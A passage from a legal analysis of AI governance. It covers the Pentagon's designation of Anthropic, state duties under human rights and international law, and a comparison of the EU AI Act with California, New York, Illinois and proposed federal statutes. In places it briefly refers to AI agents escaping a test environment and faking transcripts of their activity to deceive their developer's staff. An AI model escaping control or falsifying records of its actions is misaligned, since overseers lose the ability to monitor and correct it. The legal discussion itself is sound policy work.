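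The regulation's weakest point is its definition of a product as an "item", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers software sold without hardware. A separate directive on liability, which member states must apply from December 2026, expressly covers software. The regulation is also limited to products that consumers are likely to use, and its main concern is their health and safety. It could cover a household robot that runs on a generative model, but not a hacking test inside a laboratory or an agent that only power companies buy. The EU needed the AI Act to impose duties on model developers.

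### How two procurement laws caught Anthropic

Three months before the export order, the American government had used two procurement laws against Anthropic because the company would not drop restrictions that it considered necessary for safety. Its contracts barred the Department of Defense from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

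Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the designation under both laws. On 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the first law. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

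On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute behind it has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously" add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that no bad motive was necessary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted the department's worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

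Henderson's reading fits better with *Learning Resources*, where the Supreme Court used the neighbouring verbs to narrow "regulate". "Sabotage" and "maliciously" would narrow "manipulate" in the same way. But the majority has an answer, since extracting data need not be malicious either. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree to the rehearing.

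The majority's reading matters for the weapon case because training a model to refuse is also how developers keep it from helping people make pathogens. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. The threat is limited because the law governs what the government and its contractors buy, and Anthropic can still sell to everyone else.

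The dispute also offers a little evidence that dependence on embedded AI could make orders to switch it off hard to carry out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department considered Claude a security risk but wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and the company pointed out this contradiction to the court.

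### Whether to rely on borrowed powers

Speed is the best argument for using these powers. The export order took effect at once, but Congress might need years to pass a statute. Klarman and Conner call waiting for Congress to regulate technology "a fool's errand". Existing agencies also have lawyers, inspectors and powers to demand documents, which a new regulator would have to acquire.

But if one official can use a power quickly, the next can drop it. The duty to report safety tests ended with a change of president, although Congress had not amended the underlying Act. The duty depended on the executive's opinion of the danger, and Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Neither the public nor a developer planning its safety work for the next five years can rely on rules like these.

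Discretion also makes the rules hard to know. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, which included safety measures agreed with companies in secret. In October, a White House group on superintelligence declared that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking that companies comply and no penalty if they don't. Such a declaration is not legally binding unless a statute supports it.

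Emergency powers can also outlast the emergencies that justified them. Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA remain in force, including one declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis. A president who gained a broad power to stop AI training would probably keep it, and could use it against a company that had annoyed him. The Anthropic designation makes this a realistic worry.

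So these powers are most useful for getting information and for short, specific emergencies. Even then, officials need to prepare. Lawrence Lessig, who taught a course on these crisis powers with Jack Goldsmith in 2025, told Harvard Law School that "we're not ready to deal with the threat from this generation of technology." Klarman and Conner want the government to write down in advance which AI emergencies are plausible, which statutes would apply to each, and what would trigger their use. That would save time in a crisis, and published triggers would make it easier to notice when an official used a power for another purpose.

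None of the statutes plainly lets an official halt a dangerous training run inside an American company. The AI Kill Switch Act seems meant to fill this gap. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that the department considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Although Anthropic was the target of both the export order and the designations, it said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

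## Checking what international and human rights law requires of states

International law mostly binds states, so it cannot directly give American officials the power they lack to halt a dangerous training run, but it might oblige a government to create that power and use it. Human rights treaties require a state to protect the lives of people under its authority, and general international law requires it to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries.

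### Landfill gas and smelter fumes

In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the waste buried the houses below it, killing 39 people. Officials had received an expert warning two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. The Court hears complaints against the 46 member countries of the Council of Europe, and its case law requires them to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The rules must match the level of risk and make the people in charge take practical precautions.

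This duty would need little extension to cover the control case. If a European government let a developer repeat a hacking test from which agents had already escaped, with no licence or inspection, and people died, its position would be much like Turkey's. The United States is outside the European system. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects life, but the Senate declared that nobody could enforce the Covenant's rights in American courts without further legislation.

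The duty between states goes back to a 1941 ruling in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in Washington State. The modern rule requires due diligence, the care one could reasonably expect of a government in that position. As in negligence, a state breaches the duty by being careless, not simply because harm occurs. If OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital in Germany, their actions would not normally count as actions of the United States, so Germany would have to show that the American government had failed to supervise a danger it knew or should have known about.

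The law is unsettled on whether this duty covers harm done through computers. Governments agreed at the United Nations in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but they called this a voluntary norm. A pandemic that began in a badly supervised laboratory would fit the older cases better.

### Heatwaves and the right to private life

KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women, and the association complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut its emissions. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights agreed. The vote was 16 to one, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024).

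The Court's earlier pollution cases had involved a particular source, such as a factory, with identifiable people living nearby. Greenhouse gases come from many sources and harm people through a long chain of events, so the judges adapted those cases instead of simply applying them. Switzerland had argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The Court replied that a claimant need not prove that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. It is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". A state also cannot excuse itself by pointing to other states' failures. Governments often make the same excuse about AI, saying that if they restrain their own companies, somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway.

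The right to life applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. The judges found it questionable whether Switzerland's failings met that test, but they left the point open. They relied instead on Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private and family life, which they have long read to cover health, well-being and quality of life.

Under Article 8, each state must set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify how much it will emit until then, for example with a carbon budget. It must also set intermediate targets, show that it is meeting them and keep them up to date. States have little discretion over the aim but wide discretion over how to achieve it. Switzerland had no carbon budget and had missed its 2020 emissions target.

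Wewerinke-Singh (2025) recounts in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* that the dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, accused the majority of "judicial legislation" and thought elected bodies should set climate policy. Wewerinke-Singh, who had intervened in the case, replies that the Court left the choice of measures to Switzerland. That answer is fair on climate, because Switzerland had already accepted international targets and the judges were largely holding it to them. Eicke's objection would be stronger in an AI case, because no government has promised anything comparable, so the judges would have to invent the target themselves.

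### The International Court's climate opinion

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued a unanimous but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025, at the General Assembly's request. It held that states must use due diligence to protect the climate. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that this includes regulating private companies. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that the duty arises under customary law as well as treaties. Customary law comes from what states consistently do because they believe they are legally obliged to, and it generally binds even states that have not joined the treaties.

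The Court also held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. A state could therefore complain about a breach without having suffered special damage itself. Because extinction would harm everyone alike, that would be a considerable advantage over the American rules on standing. To get compensation, a state would still have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss.

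The International Court of Justice called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions", in a passage quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. The court added that a lasting solution would also need human will and wisdom.

### How well the climate comparison fits AI

Both courts could treat the science as settled. They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and no government in the Swiss case challenged its findings. The closest equivalent for AI is the review by Bengio and colleagues, who found no such agreement about loss of control. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it will take years to gain the IPCC's authority.

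Disagreement among experts does not by itself excuse a state from acting, since the European Court does not expect governments to wait for complete data. It looks for a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life". The risk of AI-assisted weapons probably comes closest to meeting that test, because OpenAI itself has said that one of its models can help novices create biological threats. Extinction through loss of control would be much harder to prove. A claimant would do better to complain about AI agents that could cut off power to hospitals, because many of the same precautions would reduce both dangers.

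A court can also compare countries' contributions to climate change in tonnes of emissions, while nobody has a unit for how much one laboratory adds to the risk from AI. But there are far fewer frontier developers than emitters. A hacking test run by one company is a single source with a known operator, as in the Court's older cases. In the control case, a lawyer should therefore rely on the judgment about the Istanbul rubbish tip before citing the one about Swiss heatwaves.

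The dependence case is the one that closely resembles climate change, because the harm builds up from countless ordinary activities. Under the climate rulings, a government could not defend itself by saying that other countries were automating too. It is hard to imagine what a court would order in place of a carbon budget, but it might order something narrower. The European Court also requires measures to protect people from the worst effects of climate change, and by analogy a state might have to ensure that a power company kept enough engineers to run the grid by hand.

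In climate cases, judges have drawn much of the content of states' duties from treaties. The European Court, for example, took its aims from the Paris Agreement and governments' other existing commitments. Almost no comparable commitments exist for loss of control or gradual dependence. Treaties cover the weapon case better. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", which easily covers a virus designed with a model's help. It also obliges each state to take "any necessary measures" to prevent such work on its territory. It seems reasonable to read this as including safeguards on AI models, although each government would decide which ones were necessary.

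Finally, a human rights claim needs victims. In the Swiss case, the Court let the association proceed but not the four women who joined it. Despite evidence that heat endangers people like them, they lost because an individual must show especially intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. An association worried about AI could ask for the same treatment as the Swiss one, but in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) the judges refused it to groups complaining about toxic waste near Naples. Wewerinke-Singh reports that the Court justified the climate exception by calling climate change a "common concern of humankind" that requires sharing burdens between generations. Extinction would concern humankind at least as much, but that phrase came from the UN climate treaty, and no treaty applies it to AI.

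The Convention is also hard to use against a foreign state. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against their own country and 32 others. It held that the six should have gone to the Portuguese courts first, and that a state owes its duties under the Convention mainly to people on its own territory. A family in Lisbon therefore probably could not use the Convention to challenge Britain's supervision of a laboratory in London, even though an escaped AI agent could reach Lisbon in seconds.

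### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

Governments may also claim that they need advanced AI to survive as states. The International Court of Justice faced that kind of claim in 1996, after the General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

No treaty then banned nuclear weapons completely, and the judges found no ban in customary law because several powerful states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades. They turned to the general law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Most of that law is older than the atomic bomb, but the Court interpreted it by its purpose and extended it to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The judges therefore concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of war.

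The Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Earlier in the opinion, the Court had acknowledged that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization". That danger was not enough for it to derive a complete ban from general principles when major powers thought their security depended on the weapons.

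A court asked about AI might well reason the same way, confirming that general law applies but declining to forbid development that governments consider vital. But the self-defence argument is weaker for AI, because a state that loses control of a model in a test is not responding to an attack, and a duty to test carefully does not leave it defenceless.

The judges of the International Court of Justice unanimously held that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. They based this mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which contains such a promise. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued nuclear-armed states to enforce the duty. Two years later the Court dismissed the cases that had gone forward because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed.

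### Rights and representatives for people not yet born

Most of the people who would lose from an existential catastrophe have not been born. When the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about climate change, its question mentioned "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" (United Nations, 2025). The Court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, but did not give unborn people rights of their own.

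The European Court of Human Rights similarly held that states owe their duties under the Convention to people who are alive, but that future people will bear the worst effects and have no say in current decisions. The judges treated this as a reason to review governments' choices more closely and to let associations sue. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2021 that unborn people have no fundamental rights, although the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for them. The Philippine Supreme Court had gone further in 1993, when it let children sue over logging on behalf of future generations.

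Drigo's *Future Generations in Climate Litigation* describes a recent surge in such cases. Pinto e Netto thinks courts should resist giving rights to people who do not yet exist. She argues that such rights are unnecessary, because constitutions already impose duties on the state that can protect future conditions, and that the rights may distract from present duties.

Her conclusion seems even more persuasive for extinction than for climate change. A child born in 2090 into a hotter world will exist and could complain of what earlier governments did. If everyone dies in 2040, that child will never exist, so it is hard to say whose rights anyone violated. A duty on the state avoids this problem because it does not require a future person to hold a right. Rights for future people would make more sense in the dependence case, where those people would be alive but unable to decide anything important.

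A representative can speak for future people even if those people have no rights. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot overrule them.

Many legal academics think the law could do more. In a 2021 study, Martinez and Winter surveyed over 500 of them at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects future generations, living people, animals, the environment and AI, and how much it should protect each of them. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* explains that Martinez and Winter also asked which groups could have standing and which areas of law and sources of risk mattered most.

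The respondents wanted about three times as much protection for future generations as they thought the law currently gave, according to an automatically generated summary that the EA Forum Team posted. Over two-thirds thought future people had some basis to sue, even over harms more than a century away. They considered environmental and constitutional law the most promising, and were moderately confident that law could help protect humanity from long-term existential risks. Martinez and Winter also surveyed over 1,000 American adults, who likewise wanted more legal protection for future generations.

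These answers are good evidence that academics take the idea seriously, but weaker evidence of how judges would rule. "Some basis to sue" is a low bar, and the respondents did not have to apply it to a real defendant. Even a living plaintiff, Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI in person, could not establish standing.

### Inspectors, limits and AI treaties

Even a sympathetic court would have no inspectors to send into an AI laboratory, and its judgment might take years to have any effect. After losing a climate case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024, Switzerland amended its climate laws and reported that it had complied, arguing that carbon budgets were scientifically contested. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers, the government representatives who supervise compliance with the court's judgments, asked for more information. A frontier developer can release several models in that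 time. The International Court of Justice can give a binding judgment only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

The two duties also do not limit development. Due diligence does not specify how capable a model may become or how secure a test environment must be. States would have to agree on those requirements in a treaty. If they agree on a ban but not on inspection, a state may break the ban in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention never acquired an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining.

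The only binding treaty written for AI so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is also open to countries outside Europe. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency and oversight and, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. This last duty is relevant to the dependence case, at least where automation weakens elections or public debate. Governments must also assess and manage risks and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

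The convention would add less to the control case. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt national security activities. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A court or official would have to read that exception broadly to cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Governments can either apply the convention's main duties to private companies or address the risks in some other way. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the EU and Norway have chosen to apply the duties, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has announced other measures.

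In late October 2026 the convention was still not in force. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The Council of Europe explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council member states, and the EU is not a member state. Once in force, the convention would have no inspectors or special court, and governments would report to one another on what they had done.

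Stronger treaties have been proposed but not adopted. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of such an agreement that autumn. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, published a complete draft treaty. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that GPT-4's training had probably exceeded by 2023, and would move large clusters of AI chips to sites that inspectors could monitor.

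This draft would supply the inspection and binding limits that existing law lacks. Its threshold would become outdated, as the old controls on supercomputers did, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. The draft therefore also restricts some research, but checking compliance with that restriction would be much harder than counting chips.

It would also need the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

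## Measuring what the new AI statutes add

The only binding AI treaty has no inspectors, but the European Union and three American states have passed statutes that bind frontier developers directly. Five questions help show what each statute adds to general law: which companies it covers, what they must do before anyone gets hurt, whether it applies to models that a company uses only internally, whether an official can order a company to stop, and how large the penalty for a breach is.

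### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can designate other models because of what they can do. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

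A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for that judgment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance another way.

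The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can examine a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act comes closer to providing a stop order than any other AI statute in force, but this power applies to the market, so a developer that had to withdraw a model from sale could probably keep running it in its own laboratory. The dispute over reporting the Hugging Face breach showed that it is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that never goes on sale.

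### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

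A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evaded the control of its developer or user
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack, or that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it

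In the last item, California's legislature has already adopted for its safety rules the test that Ramakrishnan wants courts to use in negligence.

SB 53 deals with models used inside the company more clearly than the AI Act does. The developer's framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, unless it writes to the office to set another "reasonable schedule". The office receives only the summary and has no right to inspect the model.

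New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of SB 53. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also report quarterly on internal use unless the office that administers the Act approves otherwise, and the office can make rules that require further disclosures.

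The RAISE Act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company's offices, owners and contacts, although the requirement resembles a licence. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

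Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. It largely follows the other two laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, but also requires large developers to pay for an annual independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin in 2028.

California and New York both left general law in place beside their new rules, so complying with either statute does not remove anyone's existing right to sue. Weil wanted this from any AI legislation. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which should help when a new kind of incident falls just outside its wording.

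The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

| Law and status | Who is covered | Duties before harm | Internal models | Power to stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, reduce risks, prevent theft | Unclear if the model never goes on sale | Withdrawal from the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
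| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries | Covered | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Covered | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Covered | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
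| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Framework that meets federal minimums, yearly audit, licensed overseer for the biggest | Covered | Suspension of training, release or internal use | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a stop order |

### What a breach costs

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum EU fine of 3% of that, or €600 million. If it could release its next model six months early by skipping tests that the Act requires, and the model earned €100 million in profit a month, the extra profit would equal the maximum fine.

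But the Commission might not discover the breach, or might impose less than the maximum fine. If the company sees a one-in-three chance of the full fine, its expected loss is €200 million, so a head start of just over two months is profitable. An early release can also win customers who build products on the model and are slow to switch. The Commission's power to withdraw the model may deter the company more than the fine, especially if Europe is a large part of its market.

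The American penalties are much smaller. If a dollar and a euro are worth the same, this company earns $1 million in about seven hours and $3 million in less than a day. A court might count several violations, but a company this profitable would probably comply to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, not because of the penalty.

California can collect the penalties from a developer that ignored its own framework even if nobody was hurt. This gives them one advantage over damages, because they can apply while the company still exists and can pay.

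### The three cases under the new statutes

In the control case, the state laws rightly apply inside the laboratory, but their incident reports may come too late. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule might cover the agents that faked transcripts of their activity in July. OpenAI could reply that the rule excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but its test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would probably win that point, but it would still have to prove the higher risk. Neither statute lets an official stop a developer from running another such test.

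A laboratory that spends billions on training but sells nothing would have fewer obligations than OpenAI, even if it were training the most dangerous model in the country. Because it has no revenue, it does not count as "large", so it need not publish a framework, and the penalties for failing to report an incident don't apply to it.

The new laws add most in the weapon case, which legislators plainly had in mind. A large developer must explain how it checks whether its model can help someone make a virus, and what it does if the model can. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude information that people can get elsewhere in a "substantially similar form." In the Florida shooting suits, OpenAI has made a similar argument about factual information. If a model assembles a workable plan from facts scattered over hundreds of papers, a court would have to decide whether the plan was already public.

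Neither state forbids a developer from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous. The developer must follow its framework, but it can change the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It can also publish the model's parameters, because the required security measures cover only unreleased parameters.

The dependence case falls outside the American definitions, which require a single incident. The AI Act defines systemic risk more widely, to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". A regulator could argue that this covers a gradual loss of human influence. But the Act places the duty to address systemic risk on the model's developer, who does not know how many engineers a power company has let go.

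The AI Act's other rules, on high-risk uses, come closer. Once they apply, a company that uses AI as a safety component in supplying electricity will have to assign a competent person to oversee it. That requirement could have kept an engineer in the power company's control room, but it would not show how many other companies could no longer work without the same model.

### Whether disclosure prevents harm

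Publishing a safety plan does not stop an agent or a virus. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can write a vague one that is hard to violate.

Defenders of the law can answer that it turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. If a large developer ignores its own framework, or makes misleading statements about following it, California's attorney general can sue. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to his office, and can go to court if the company retaliates. After an accident, a victim's lawyer can use the framework to show what precautions the developer thought necessary. These gains are real but depend on someone finding out that the company didn't follow its framework.

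The audits in Illinois address that weakness. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reporting to outside verification. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complies, so it could approve a company that fully followed a bad plan.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed different ways of organising checks on AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before auditing AI systems. SB 813 carried the greater risk, because protection from some lawsuits would have removed one reason for developers to stay careful after certification.

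The FRONTIER Act would also require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed private overseer, which it calls an independent verification organisation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the overseer could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

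This goes well beyond an audit of paperwork. But developers would choose and pay their own overseers, much as banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. The bill would require yearly reports to Congress on the overseers' independence. It might be safer for the government to assign the overseers and collect their fees from developers. The test the overseers would apply is also lenient, since an optimist about AI could expect benefits large enough to outweigh a considerable chance of disaster.

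### Thresholds that age

All these laws use training computation to decide which developers to cover. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2030. That is below even the European threshold, but the new model would be just as useful to somebody making a weapon.

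California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. SB 53 counts the computation used for a model's original training and for the developer's later modifications. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The EU is better prepared because the Commission can amend the EU's threshold and designate individual models below it.

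The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by rule, but Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds makes sense if routine models keep using more computation, but it would not address dangerous models that need less.

Thresholds are easier to defend as a way of choosing which companies to examine than as a measure of danger. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Thresholds work while the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. They will work less well once smaller companies can reproduce those abilities, and the legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that further legislation may then be needed to cover such companies.

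Wang and colleagues' warning about technical proxies also applies to revenue. The FRONTIER Act would partly correct for this by taking into account what a company spends on AI, but most of its duties still wouldn't apply to a company with less than $50 million in revenue.

### How much the large companies shaped the rules

New York's law became much weaker before it took effect. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to changes. The replacement version drops the ban, and its penalties are a tenth as large.

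In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul justified this by objecting to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model precisely. But juries in negligence cases judge unreasonable risk every day, so the vagueness did not make a ban impossible.

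SB 53 also stays close to what the largest developers were already doing. Its findings describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice. Complying was therefore easy for those companies, but the law now also binds less careful competitors, and no company it covers can quietly abandon its framework. The industry does not always get its way, however. Illinois required audits even though, as Skadden notes, the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

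### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord is not legally binding. A president cannot create new duties for private companies by signing a document with them unless a statute gives him that power, and Congress has not passed one here. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the accord, and nobody could enforce it in court.

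The promise might still have some indirect legal effect. If a company advertised its compliance but had no auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deception. A claimant in a negligence case could cite the accord as evidence of what developers considered reasonable. The promise would also become enforceable in California if a company wrote it into its framework there.

### Congress and the state laws

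Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute in early December 2026. Congress could pass one that overrides (preempts) state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

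Since then the administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge those laws. The lawyers still have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, so the order doesn't cancel any state law by itself.

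Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

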